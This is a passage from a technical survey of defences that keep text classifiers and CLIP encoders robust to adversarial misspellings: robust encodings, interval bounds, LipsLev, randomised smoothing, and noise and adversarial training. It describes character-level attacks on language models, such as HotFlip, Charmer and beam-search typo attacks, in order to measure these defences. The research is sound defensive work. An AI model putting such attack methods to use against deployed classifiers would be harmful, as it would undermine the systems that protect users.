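When "at" and "about" share a cluster only because the rare word "abet" links them, the encoding loses a useful distinction between two common words. Jones and colleagues' second method, agglomerative clustering, allows a little instability to avoid such losses.

Let $\rho(w)$ be the relative frequency of a word, and let $B_\pi(w)$ be the set of codes that its permitted typos can receive. The stability of a clustering $C$ is

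$$\mathrm{Stab}(C)=-\sum_{i}\rho(w_i)\,|B_\pi(w_i)| .$$

The best possible value is $-1$, which means that every word always keeps a single code. Sending each typo to its most frequent neighbour helps because any extra codes then fall on rarer words.

For fidelity, each word $w_i$ has a vector $v_i$ with a single 1 in its own position, and each cluster has the frequency-weighted average $\mu$ of its words' vectors. With $c(i)$ as the cluster of word $i$,

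$$\mathrm{Fid}(C)=-\sum_{i}\rho(w_i)\,\lVert v_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2 .$$

For a cluster of two words with frequencies $a$ and $b$, this penalty is $2ab/(a+b)$, which is small when one word is rare and large when both are common. The penalty takes this form because a model trained on a code that usually stands for "at" will treat the code as "at", which harms only the few sentences containing the rarer word.

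A weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 combines the two:

$$\Phi(C)=\gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}(C)+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}(C).$$

The algorithm starts with every word in its own cluster. It repeatedly merges the pair of clusters connected by an edge that raises $\Phi$ the most, and stops when no merge would raise it. Both terms of $\Phi$ are negative costs, so the method makes sense only if it maximises $\Phi$, as Jones and colleagues say in their main description. In other places they write that they minimise $\Phi$, and the pseudocode in their appendix keeps merges that lower it.

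To see the algorithm at work, suppose the five example words make up the whole vocabulary, with invented frequencies of 50% for "at", 30% for "about", 12% for "aunt" and 4% each for "abrupt" and "abet". With $\gamma=0.3$, the value that Jones and colleagues used, the steps are:

| Step | Stab | Fid | $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with five separate words | −1.28 | 0 | −0.896 |
| Merge "at" and "aunt" | −1.12 | −0.194 | −0.842 |
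| Add "abet" to them | −1.08 | −0.257 | −0.833 |
| Merge "about" and "abrupt" | −1.04 | −0.328 | −0.826 |
| Merge everything (rejected) | −1.00 | −0.642 | −0.893 |

At the start, typos of "abet" can receive four different codes: its own and those of "at", "aunt" and "about". At the end there are two clusters, and "abet" is the only word whose typos can still fall into both. For example, the typo "abot" gets the code for "about". Merging the two clusters would remove this last instability, but it would also make "at" and "about" indistinguishable, and that loss would far outweigh the gain in stability.

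Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives the connected components, and setting it to 1 leaves every word separate. On SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences, raising $\gamma$ from 0 at first improved robust accuracy because the model could distinguish more words. Beyond a certain point, robust accuracy fell because more typos changed the encoding.

### Why exact robust accuracy becomes computable

A typical sentence has far too many permitted misspellings to test one by one. But the classifier only sees encodings, and there are few of those. Since the front end encodes each word on its own, a program can go through the typos of one word at a time and collect the codes they receive. The number of possible encodings of a sentence $x_1,\dots,x_L$ is then

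$$|B_\alpha(x)|=\prod_{i=1}^{L}|B_\pi(x_i)| .$$

If three words in a sentence can each receive two codes and every other word only one, the sentence has eight possible encodings. Running the classifier on all eight covers every permitted misspelling. If all eight answers are correct, no permitted attack can succeed.

This shortcut does not work for a word recogniser that uses context. A typo in one word can change the recogniser's output for the next, so a program cannot check each word separately and would have to search through combinations of typos.

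Often no search is needed, because every permitted typo leads to the same encoding. The table gives the percentage of test examples where this is true. In RTE, the task is to determine whether one passage implies another.

| Clusters | SST-2 | RTE | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected components | 86.9 | 40.4 | 61.9 |
| Agglomerative | 65.6 | 25.2 | 45.9 |

Most of the remaining SST-2 and RTE examples had fewer than nine encodings under agglomerative clustering. Across all six tasks, 0.009% of examples had more than 10,000 encodings, and Jones and colleagues counted those as successful attacks. With agglomerative clusters and BERT, the average robust accuracy was 71.3%.

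The same enumeration also covers an attacker who can edit only a few words. In all six tasks, an attacker limited to four words could do as much damage as one who could edit every word. A limit on the number of typos per message would therefore give little protection unless it were very strict.

Jones and colleagues also built connected components for an attacker who can freely reorder a word's inner letters. Each cluster then corresponds to a first letter, a last letter and an unordered collection of inner letters, much like the input to the semi-character network. No reordering can change any word's code, even for words outside the vocabulary, so clean accuracy and robust accuracy are identical.

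### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only the edits in $B(w)$. It does not cover changing a first letter, making two edits in one word or deleting a space, and RobEn can fail badly against such edits.

Even for permitted edits, the clusters fully protect only vocabulary words. If a review mentions a rare surname that is not in the vocabulary, the surname may receive the unknown code while one of its typos is one edit away from a common word and receives that word's code. This is why some examples in the table above have more than one encoding even with connected components.

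A stable answer can also be wrong, and RobEn's clusters lower clean accuracy by about ten percentage points on average with BERT.

The guarantee is also harder to use on live messages. In a benchmark, the researchers know the original sentence and can check all its misspellings. A deployed system receives only text that an attacker may have altered. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that the check must then cover every original that could have led to the received text. For RobEn, that would mean listing the words that each received string could have come from. "Abot" could have been "about" or "abet", so the classifier would have to give the same answer for both words' codes.

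### Interval bounds for a trained model

Researchers can also do without a front end by training the main model so that they can prove its answers are stable. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues did this for character-level classifiers in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019). Their attacker may replace up to three characters in a movie-review sentence with neighbouring keys. Even a short sentence like "you 've seen them a million times ." has 2,951 such versions.

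The method finds a region that contains the embeddings of all these versions. Let $x_0$ be the embedded sentence and $d_1, d_2, \dots$ the changes that individual replacements make to it. A sentence with three replacements is then the average of three points, each of which exaggerates one change threefold:

$$x_0+d_1+d_2+d_3=\tfrac13\big[(x_0+3d_1)+(x_0+3d_2)+(x_0+3d_3)\big].$$

The program therefore needs to consider only the exaggerated single replacements and everything between them. It passes each of these replacements through the model's first layer and records the lowest and highest value of every neuron.

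From there it tracks only the ranges. For a layer that computes $Wz+b$, with $W^+$ and $W^-$ as the positive and negative parts of the weights, the new limits are

$$\underline z'=W^+\underline z+W^-\overline z+b,\qquad \overline z'=W^+\overline z+W^-\underline z+b .$$

For example, if a neuron computes $2a-3b+1$, with $a$ between 0 and 1 and $b$ between 1 and 2, its output lies between −5 and 0. At the last layer, the program compares the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of every other class. If the correct class's score is higher in every comparison, no permitted replacement can change the answer.

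The ranges are often wider than they need to be. If two neurons always have the same value between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic allows anything from −1 to 1. Such errors build up from layer to layer, and for an ordinary model the final ranges are usually too wide to prove anything. Huang and colleagues therefore included the ranges in training. Their loss combines the usual error with the error on the worst scores that the ranges allow:

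$$L=\kappa\,\ell(z,y)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z,y).$$

Here $z$ holds the model's ordinary scores, $\hat z$ the worst-case scores, $y$ the correct answer and $\ell$ the usual classification loss. Training starts with $\kappa=1$ and gradually lowers it to 0.25.

To measure robust accuracy exactly, Huang and colleagues tried every combination of up to three replacements, which meant up to 1.4 million versions of a sentence. They compared the result with accuracy under HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose replacements:

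| Training method | Clean accuracy, % | Accuracy under HotFlip, % | Robust accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Random typos | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Interval bounds | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

The adversarially trained model scores slightly higher than the interval-trained one under HotFlip, but its robust accuracy is far lower. HotFlip missed successful attacks on almost half of the test sentences.

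The interval-trained model's robust accuracy is 73.1% in the table, not the 74.9% that Jones and colleagues give when they compare RobEn with interval bounds. The 74.9% is the adversarially trained model's accuracy under HotFlip. RobEn with BERT reached 80.7% on SST-2, but against a different attacker. RobEn allows an edit in every word, including insertions and deletions, but protects the first and last letters. Huang and colleagues allow only three replacements per sentence, but these can fall anywhere, as when "your" becomes "tour". Each attacker can therefore make edits that the other can't, and BERT is also a much stronger model than Huang and colleagues' small network.

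That network had one convolutional layer, which reads a few neighbouring characters at a time, followed by a simple output layer. Jones and colleagues explain that the method does not work for BERT because different typos split a word into different numbers of tokens, and because BERT's activation functions make the bounds hard to compute. Training for interval bounds must also be repeated for each task, whereas a RobEn encoding needs to be built only once.

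### Limiting how much one edit can change

Interval bounds also work poorly for insertions and deletions, which shift all the characters that follow. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* introduces LipsLev, which handles them by limiting how much a single edit can change the model's scores.

Let $g(S)$ be the margin by which the predicted class beats another class on text $S$. The method finds a number $G$, called a Lipschitz constant, such that

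$$|g(S)-g(S')|\le G\cdot d(S,S')$$

for any two texts, where $d$ is their edit distance. The margin can then fall by at most $G$ per edit, so the answer is safe for $\lfloor g(S)/G\rfloor$ edits. With a margin of 2.3 and $G=1$, it is safe for two. With more than two classes, the smallest result over the competing classes counts.

For a convolutional classifier, $G$ is at most a product with one factor per layer:

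$$G=\lVert w_{\hat y}-w_y\rVert_r\cdot\prod_{i}M(K^{(i)})\cdot M(E).$$

The factor $M(E)$ is the largest change that one edit can make to the embeddings. It is the length of the longest character embedding (for an insertion or deletion) or the greatest distance between two embeddings (for a replacement), whichever is larger. Each $M(K^{(i)})$ limits how much a convolutional layer can amplify that change, and the first factor does the same for the difference between two class scores. The subscript $r$ specifies the norm.

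Multiplying worst cases this way usually gives a very large $G$. One ordinarily trained movie-review classifier had a $G$ of about 129, so it would need a margin above 129 to be safe against a single edit. LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by its factor during training, which keeps $G$ at 1 or below. The constraint limits what the model can learn. In that experiment, clean accuracy was 87% without it and 67% with it.

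On AG-News, a dataset of news items to sort by topic, the best LipsLev model had a clean accuracy of 74.80%. The next table shows how much of that accuracy remains after one or two edits, measured in four ways. Charmer is a character attack that Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024.

| Measurement | One edit, % | Two edits, % |
|---|---|---|
| Proved by LipsLev | 38.80 | 13.93 |
| Proved by interval bounds | 29.10 | not possible |
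| Exact, by trying every edit | 62.07 | too slow |
| Accuracy under Charmer | 62.20 | 46.47 |

The model is robust to one edit on 62% of the texts, but LipsLev proves this for only 39%. For two edits, the true figure is between 14% and 46%. LipsLev is much faster, though, taking about 0.01 seconds per text, compared with about 30 seconds for interval bounds or for trying every edit.

The results vary with the kind of text. On movie-review sentences, interval bounds proved up to 34% for one edit, and LipsLev at most 19%. On much longer news articles, LipsLev proved 91% for one edit and 75% for two, though that test used only 50 articles. One changed character probably matters less in a longer text.

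LipsLev's attacker can make only one or two character changes in the whole text, but they can fall anywhere, including on spaces and first letters. RobEn's attacker can misspell every word, but only between its first and last letters. LipsLev's kind of guarantee is therefore more useful when the main concern is a few arbitrary edits, and RobEn's when it is many small typos.

LipsLev is difficult to extend to current language models, partly because it does not cover the ways their tokenizers split text. Attention, the operation these models use to relate words to one another, is another obstacle. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, explain that standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant because it multiplies parts of the input together. They describe replacements that have a bound, but the bound grows with the length of the text. LipsLev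 is the only certificate for language models in their survey, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on such methods, calls it a first step.

### Certificates by random deletion

Randomised smoothing can provide guarantees for larger models because it treats the model as a black box. The method makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one and picks the most common label. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) alters the copies by deleting words.

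Suppose each copy loses 90% of its words at random, and an attacker has replaced one word of the text. That word is missing from 90% of the copies, which are then no different from copies of the original. The attack can therefore change a class's share of the vote by at most 10 percentage points. If the attacker replaces $k$ words and the class originally had a share $p$, its new share is at least

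$$p-(1-0.9^k).$$

A class with 99% of the vote still has at least 52% after six words are replaced, so the answer cannot change. AdaptDel also covers inserted and deleted words. It deletes a larger proportion of words from longer texts because they can usually lose more and still be classified.

AdaptDel, applied to RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, guaranteed that answers on film reviews would withstand an average of 2.9 word edits. Accuracy on unedited reviews was 88.0%, compared with 93.5% for RoBERTa alone. For spam detection, the average was 6.3 word edits, and accuracy on unedited text barely changed. Because the method counts edits by whole words, an attacker can garble a word completely and use only one edit. But the reviews average 231 words, so the guarantee covers changes to only a small fraction of the words in each review, whereas RobEn's covers a typo in every word.

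The guarantee also holds with only 95% confidence, because the system estimates the vote shares from a sample. Certifying each film review took 5,000 runs of the model, or about three seconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

*CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models, but it counts only replaced words. It does not cover an attacker who adds or removes a space, since this changes the number of words.

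Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation with ProxC, which replaces most of the repeated runs with a quick test. They tune the test on a sample of ordinary inputs so that it seldom accepts an answer that an attacker has changed. In an experiment on images, checking an answer took one run instead of 1,950, but the method certified 56% of the images, compared with 70% for full smoothing. The guarantee also applies only to inputs on average, not to any particular message. At a setting of 5%, the test should wrongly accept a changed answer for at most 5% of inputs.

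## How is a model trained to withstand misspelled text?

Training on misspelled text works with almost any model and doesn't slow the finished system. Unlike the certified methods above, which either restrict the model or run it many times for each answer, it doesn't prove that any answer is safe.

### Training on random typos

Noise augmentation needs only a simple program that makes random typos. The one in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) randomly picks 10% of the words in each training text and deletes, swaps, inserts or substitutes characters in them. "Eiffel Tower" might become "Eiffel Towr", but the correct answer to the question stays the same.

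Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss $\ell$, which measures how wrong the model's output is. If $q(x'\mid x)$ is the probability that the noise program turns text $x$ into $x'$, noise augmentation minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q(\cdot\mid x_i)}\;\ell(f_\theta(x'),y_i).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the typos the program might make. In practice, training approximates this average with a few randomly misspelled copies of each example, usually alongside the clean version.

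The choice of $q$ affects how well the model handles different kinds of misspelling. Sperduti and Moreo report that when Heigold and colleagues trained translation and word-tagging systems on one kind of noise and tested them on others, all the systems did noticeably worse on the others. Sperduti and Moreo add that programs that generate noise tend to produce too many misspellings of certain types, and that the misspellings people use change over time.

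### Training on the worst typo

Adversarial training replaces the average with a maximum over $B(x_i)$, the set of permitted versions of $x_i$:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\max_{x'\in B(x_i)}\ell(f_\theta(x'),y_i).$$

Suppose a sentence has 100 permitted typos. The model handles 99 of them well, with a loss of 0.05 each, but the other causes an error and has a loss of 4. Noise augmentation minimizes the average loss, which is already only 0.09, so it changes the model little. Adversarial training minimizes the maximum loss, which is 4, so it concentrates on the one typo that an attacker would use.

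If $\ell$ were 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this objective would equal 1 minus the robust accuracy. Training needs a smoother loss because a count of errors has no useful gradient.

### TRADES: a penalty for disagreement

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split errors under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of examples that the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right without an attack but would get wrong after some permitted change. In the earlier example of ten sentences, the natural error is 10% (one sentence) and the boundary error is 70% (seven sentences).

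Their method, TRADES, has a term for each part. It was designed for images, but it also works for text. In the notation of *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), the loss for one example is

$$\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x')\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big).$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the set of probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they are identical. If the model assigns a 95% probability of being positive to a clean review and 90% to a misspelled copy, the penalty before weighting is 0.02. If the misspelling lowers the probability to 40%, the penalty is 1.14.

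The first term rewards correct answers on clean text, and the second rewards giving the same answer after an edit, whether or not it is correct. A model that called every review positive would incur no penalty from the second term, so that term's weight $\beta$ must not be too large.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with numbers between 0 and 1, divided into narrow stripes with alternating labels. The attacker can move any number into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no errors on unaltered numbers, but the attacker can make it wrong every time. A classifier that always gives the same label is right half the time, with or without an attack. Spelling creates a similar conflict wherever words with different meanings, such as "bear" and "beer", differ by one letter.

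### Why the worst typo is hard to find

Both adversarial objectives contain a maximum that training has to find or approximate. For images, the usual method is projected gradient descent. The attack uses the gradient to find the small change to the pixels that raises the loss fastest, makes that change, moves any pixel that has changed too much back within the limit, and repeats.

Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, because there is no character partway between an r and an e. A gradient can estimate the effect of moving an embedding slightly, but a typo often replaces one token with several, and a gradient computed for the original input has no entries for the extra tokens. In their 2024 paper on character attacks, Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that finding the best attack on text is NP-hard even for some simple classifiers, which means that no known algorithm solves every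 such problem without becoming impractically slow as texts get longer.

Some researchers keep the gradient method by attacking the embeddings instead of the text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to a 2017 paper by Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, which shifts each token's embedding within a small region. But a shifted embedding usually matches no real token, so the model trains on inputs that nobody could type. In later work on attacks that replace words, Hou and colleagues got much better robustness by searching for real altered texts during training.

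Searching means trying misspellings, and even a short sentence has many. "The movie was miserable" has 23 characters. If the attacker can use 26 lowercase letters and the space anywhere in a lowercase copy of the sentence, these are the strings one edit away:

| Edit | Calculation | Distinct strings |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a character | 23 | 23 |
| Replace a character | 23 × 26 | 598 |
| Insert a character | 24 × 27 − 23 | 625 |
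| Total | | 1,246 |

The subtraction removes duplicates, since adding a second m before or after an existing m gives the same string. Two edits give several hundred thousand possibilities.

If a noise program picks one of the 1,246 one-edit strings at random on each pass through the training data, 30 passes cover at most 2.4% of them. If only one of those strings causes the model to make an error, the chance that training included it is also about 2.4%. With two edits, 30 passes cover less than 0.01% of the possible strings.

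Training on random typos can help more than these figures suggest, because a model that learns to handle "misrable" may also cope better with "mserable". But the method does not focus training on the typos that still cause errors.

### The training loop and its cost

Adversarial training repeats the following steps:

1. Take a batch of examples and attack the model with its current weights, keeping the most harmful misspelling found for each example.
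2. Substitute these misspellings for the clean examples or add them to the batch. TRADES uses both versions.
3. Hold the misspellings fixed and update the weights to reduce the loss.
4. Attack the updated model with the next batch, since its weaknesses may have changed.

Step 3 treats each misspelling as an ordinary training example. Danskin's theorem, a result about minimising a maximum, justifies this only if the attack has found the true worst case. If it hasn't, the model may learn to resist only that attack. Huang and colleagues' adversarially trained model did well under HotFlip but had low robust accuracy, which shows how large the gap between the two can be.

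A more thorough attack needs more computation. An ordinary update runs the model forwards once on each example and then backwards to compute the gradient. The attack adds another forward run for every misspelling it tries. Charmer, the 2024 attack, first tests every position in the text and then tries every character at the $n$ most promising positions. Finding one edit to "the movie was miserable" takes 75 runs with $n=1$ and 607 with $n=20$. The number of runs also depends on the length of the text, which makes it hard to process different texts together in a batch.

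### LEAF: a faster attack for training

*Robustness in Both Domains* introduces LEAF, a method for training CLIP with an attack designed to run on whole batches. CLIP gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion reuse CLIP's text encoder, so a typo that shifts a caption's embedding can also change the generated image.

LEAF trains a copy of the text encoder, $f_\theta$, to give misspelled captions the embeddings that the original encoder, $f_0$, gives the clean ones:

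$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{x'\in B(x_i)}\lVert f_0(x_i)-f_\theta(x')\rVert^2 .$$

This requires no labels. Because $f_0$ does not change during training, the new encoder cannot reduce the loss by giving every text the same embedding. Existing systems can also use the new encoder without retraining their other parts.

For each caption, the attack chooses $\rho$ random positions, tries a space at each one, and keeps the position with the highest loss. It then tries $\rho$ random characters there and again keeps the one with the highest loss. Every caption takes $2\rho$ trials regardless of length, so the program can attack the whole batch in two rounds. With $\rho=50$, each caption takes 100 trials, more than the faster version of Charmer needs for "the movie was miserable". For a text that short, LEAF's advantage comes from processing many texts at once.

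Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared the attacks by training a small CLIP text encoder on each for one pass through the data. They tested the encoders on AG-News, where CLIP sorts news items by comparing their embeddings with those of pictures representing the topics. They measured attack accuracy after one edit chosen by Charmer with $n=20$.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy, % | Attack accuracy, % | Seconds to attack 128 texts |
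|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer, $n=20$ | 76.70 | 60.17 | 118.19 |
| Charmer, $n=1$ | 76.37 | 60.20 | 15.17 |
| LEAF, $\rho=50$ | 76.63 | 59.80 | 3.23 |
| LEAF, $\rho=20$ | 76.87 | 58.30 | 1.83 |

LEAF with $\rho=50$ came within half a point of both Charmer versions and was about five times as fast as the faster Charmer version. The main LEAF models trained for 30 passes through 80,000 captions. At the speeds in the table, the attacks alone would take about 17 hours with LEAF at $\rho=50$ and 26 days with Charmer at $n=20$.

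### How much the search adds to random noise

LEAF makes a single random edit when $\rho=1$, so its experiments also compare random typos with searched ones under the same objective. The next table gives results for a larger encoder, ViT-L/14, including accuracy on ImageNet, a test in which CLIP identifies photographs by comparing them with short descriptions.

| Text encoder | ImageNet, clean, % | AG-News, clean, % | AG-News, one Charmer edit, % |
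|---|---|---|---|
| Before LEAF training | 74.7 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| Random edits, $\rho=1$ | 74.7 | 78.2 | 54.4 |
| Searched edits, $\rho=5$ | 74.8 | 78.3 | 58.6 |
| Searched edits, $\rho=50$ | 72.6 | 78.0 | 63.2 |
| Searched edits, $\rho=50$, new words allowed | 65.5 | 78.2 | 66.3 |

Random edits alone gave just over half of the improvement achieved with $\rho=50$ (9.9 of 18.7 points), without lowering ImageNet accuracy. Searching for harmful edits added the rest but lowered ImageNet accuracy by about two points.

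In the last row, the attack is allowed to turn one English word into another. Training on "beer" as a misspelling of "bear" teaches the encoder to treat the two as the same. The embeddings of different ImageNet labels then move closer together, and ImageNet accuracy falls by nine points. RobEn has the same problem when it puts "at" and "aunt" in one cluster. To reduce this problem, the other LEAF runs reject any edit that does not reduce the number of dictionary words in the caption.

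LEAF also helped larger encoders. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues left CLIP's image encoder unchanged, LEAF raised accuracy under one Charmer edit from 44.7% to 60.1% for ViT-L/14, from 37.6% to 50.2% for ViT-H/14, and from 35.8% to 47.4% for ViT-g/14. Clean accuracy on AG-News changed by at most half a point.

Short movie reviews remained easy to attack. On SST-2, a ViT-L/14 model with both encoders trained to resist attacks scored 71.9% on clean text and 23.2% after one edit. The original CLIP scored 6.8% after one edit.

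In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) tested seven models, including a LEAF-trained ViT-H/14, by making everyday changes to 190 video-search queries and measuring how much the ranking of about a million video frames changed. The LEAF model was among the most stable, particularly for typos and changes to punctuation or capitalization. But these edits still changed its rankings, and it remained sensitive to paraphrases, which its training had not covered.

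### Noise training for large language models

The repeated attacks are less practical for large language models, which already take much more computation to train. Sperduti and Moreo note that few new methods against misspellings have appeared since these models arrived, probably because experiments with the models take so much computation. Adding random noise takes less computation than the attacks.

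Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, further trained Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on randomly damaged text. They tested it on inputs with the inner letters of words shuffled, words missing or replaced, or irrelevant sentences added. The training generally helped, most clearly when the model had to find an answer in a passage. Gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions about science and common sense, and no single amount of noise was best for every task.

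A further experiment tested different amounts of noise on a much smaller model that continues number sequences. The damage was wrong or missing numbers, so the results may not carry over to spelling. Before noise training, the model's accuracy stayed at 50% or above until 40% of the numbers were damaged. Training on sequences with half their numbers damaged raised that limit to 90% and barely affected accuracy on undamaged sequences, which went from 99.9% to 99.7%. Accuracy on undamaged sequences fell to 92.2% with 70% damage in training and to 60.0% with 90%. Both also improved robustness less than training with 50% damage.

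## Which defence did better against attackers limited to inner-letter typos?

Front ends did better in the two main comparisons, both run on BERT. Pruthi and colleagues found that a word recogniser protected BERT much better than training on misspelled text did, and Jones and colleagues found that robust encodings did better than the recogniser. Neither study tested a strong form of adversarial training, so it is less clear how much worse a well-trained model would do.

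### One or two typos in a movie review

To attack their sentiment classifiers with one edit, Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted swap, drop, insertion and keyboard replacement until one changed the answer. With two edits, they kept the single edit that left the classifier least confident, then tried every edit to the remaining words. The one-edit search covered every possible edit, so its results are exact robust accuracies for that attacker. The two-edit results are only upper limits, because a different first edit might have led to a successful attack.

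Both training methods started from the already trained BERT classifier. For noise augmentation, the researchers doubled the training set by adding reviews that each contained one random typo, then trained the classifier further. For adversarial training, they repeatedly added misspelled reviews that fooled the current classifier and retrained it, stopping when accuracy under attack no longer improved on held-out reviews. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

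| Defence | Swap | Drop | Add | Keyboard | One edit, any type | Two edits, any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 59.2 | 46.2 | 54.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Noise augmentation | 68.3 | 62.7 | 43.6 | 57.7 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 69.2 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 60.1 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| After the Deadline (spell checker) | 84.5 | 73.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 85.5 | 78.9 | 70.4 | 75.3 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
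| Recogniser, background model | 89.1 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3 | 81.1 | 78.0 | 78.8 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The recogniser with the neutral backoff beat adversarial training by 28 points under one edit and by 48 under two. Noise augmentation helped slightly against swaps, drops and keyboard typos but not against insertions, which an attacker free to pick the type of edit will use. After two edits of any type, the models trained with adversarial training and noise augmentation both did worse than BERT with no defence.

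The front ends helped word-level classifiers much less. Under one edit, the neutral backoff raised accuracy from 58.6% to 63.2%, but the spell checker After the Deadline lowered it to 55.8%. This is probably because a spell checker can turn misspellings that a word-level model would treat alike into different wrong words, which gives the attacker more options. Pruthi and colleagues did not try either training method on these classifiers.

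They also attacked BERT on 200 sentence pairs from a paraphrase test, in which the model decides whether two sentences mean the same. Accuracy fell from 89.0% to 60.0% after one edit and 31.0% after two. With the pass-through recogniser, accuracy was 84.5% after one edit and 81.5% after two, and with After the Deadline it was 75.8% and 61.6%. This test didn't include models trained on noise either.

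### Why training on the task helped so little

Pruthi and colleagues noticed that the trained models made few errors on their training examples but failed against attacks on words they had not seen in training. They suggest that the recogniser learns from a more direct signal. It is trained with a correct answer for every word, while a sentiment classifier has only one label for the whole sentence. If the review says "a beuatiful, moving triumph", the classifier can get the label right from "moving" and "triumph" and learn almost nothing about "beuatiful".

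The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others. The pass-through recogniser was trained on the same movie reviews as the classifier, without the larger background collection, and still beat adversarial training by 21 points, so extra text can't explain most of the gap. But most swaps leave the semi-character input unchanged, so the recogniser doesn't have to learn to correct them. Insertions do change the input, which makes them a better test, and there the lead over adversarial training was 20 points.

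LEAF offers some indirect support, since its target embeddings carry more information than a label and even random typos helped there. But CLIP is a different kind of model, so the comparison is loose.

### A typo in every word

Jones and colleagues let the attacker make one inner edit in every word. If the attacker could edit only two words, as in the earlier study, a movie-review sentence would have about five million possible versions on average, a tiny fraction of the number possible when every word can be edited.

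They used six tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. Besides SST-2 and RTE, these were MRPC and QQP (judging whether two texts mean the same thing), MNLI (similar to RTE) and QNLI (judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question). For noise augmentation, they added four randomly misspelled copies of each training example. They trained a new recogniser on each task's text, using the neutral backoff because it had done best in the earlier study.

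| System | SST-2 | MRPC | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, attack accuracy | 8.7 | 10.0 | 17.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| Noise augmentation, attack accuracy | 17.1 | 1.0 | 27.6 | 15.4 | 10.7 | 1.4 | 12.2 |
| Recogniser, attack accuracy | 53.2 | 30.1 | 52.0 | 23.0 | 32.3 | 21.3 | 35.3 |
| Agglomerative encodings, attack accuracy | 82.1 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 65.3 | 74.5 | 52.7 | 73.4 |
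| Agglomerative encodings, robust accuracy | 80.7 | 80.9 | 81.4 | 62.8 | 71.9 | 49.8 | 71.3 |

The recogniser again did far better than noise augmentation, but its average of 35.3% is still poor. Five of the tasks have two possible answers and MNLI has three, so a program that ignored the text and always gave each task's most common answer would average at least 47%, whatever the attacker did. Only the encodings beat that average, and their robust accuracy on RTE, 49.8%, is no better than the program would achieve on that task.

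### How far to trust the gap

The training baselines in both studies were weak. One random typo per review, or four misspelled copies per example, covers almost none of the typos an attacker can make. The adversarial training that Pruthi and colleagues used did search for misleading typos, but it chose among them at random instead of looking for the most harmful. It also didn't penalize the model for making different predictions on clean and altered text, as TRADES does.

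Jones and colleagues give two reasons for not including an adversarial-training baseline. The first is that earlier results, including those of Pruthi and colleagues, suggested that training on attacks found by trial and error helps little more than training on random noise. The second is that the stronger gradient method used for images does not work with BERT's subwords. The first reason rests partly on the weak baseline just described, where adversarial training beat noise augmentation by six points against one-edit attacks and four against two-edit attacks. A gain of that size would not have changed the ranking in the second study. A more thorough search during training might have produced a larger gain, but neither experiment can show how much larger.

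The attacks were also unequal, but the encodings faced the harder one, which strengthens the case for them. Jones and colleagues attacked BERT, noise augmentation and the recogniser with a beam search, which went through the sentence one word at a time and kept the five most promising versions. To save time, it tried only four random typos in short words and only deletions in longer ones. It therefore never tried insertions in long words, although insertions did the most damage to BERT in the earlier study. The recogniser's true robust accuracy is probably well below the 35.3% it scored. The encodings scored 71.3% under an exhaustive check and 73.4% under the same beam search, so their like-for-like lead over the recogniser is 38 points.

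Some of that lead may come from the recogniser's small vocabulary of 10,000 words, compared with 100,000 for the encodings. Its neutral backoff erases any word outside that vocabulary, even if it is spelled correctly. A better recogniser would probably have narrowed the gap without closing it. When Jayanthi and colleagues added ELMo's word representations to a pass-through recogniser, accuracy after two edits rose from 52.4% to 58.0% for a word-level sentiment classifier, but only from 39.8% to 41.0% for a character-level one.

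Jones and colleagues also compare results across the two studies. On movie reviews, their encodings reached 80.7% with a typo allowed in every word, against 75.0% for the recogniser with a single typo in the whole sentence. The encodings scored higher against a harder attack, but the classifiers differed. The GLUE version of the task includes labelled phrases as well as full sentences, which gives BERT more training examples and could explain part of the 5.7-point difference.

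### Other comparisons on typos

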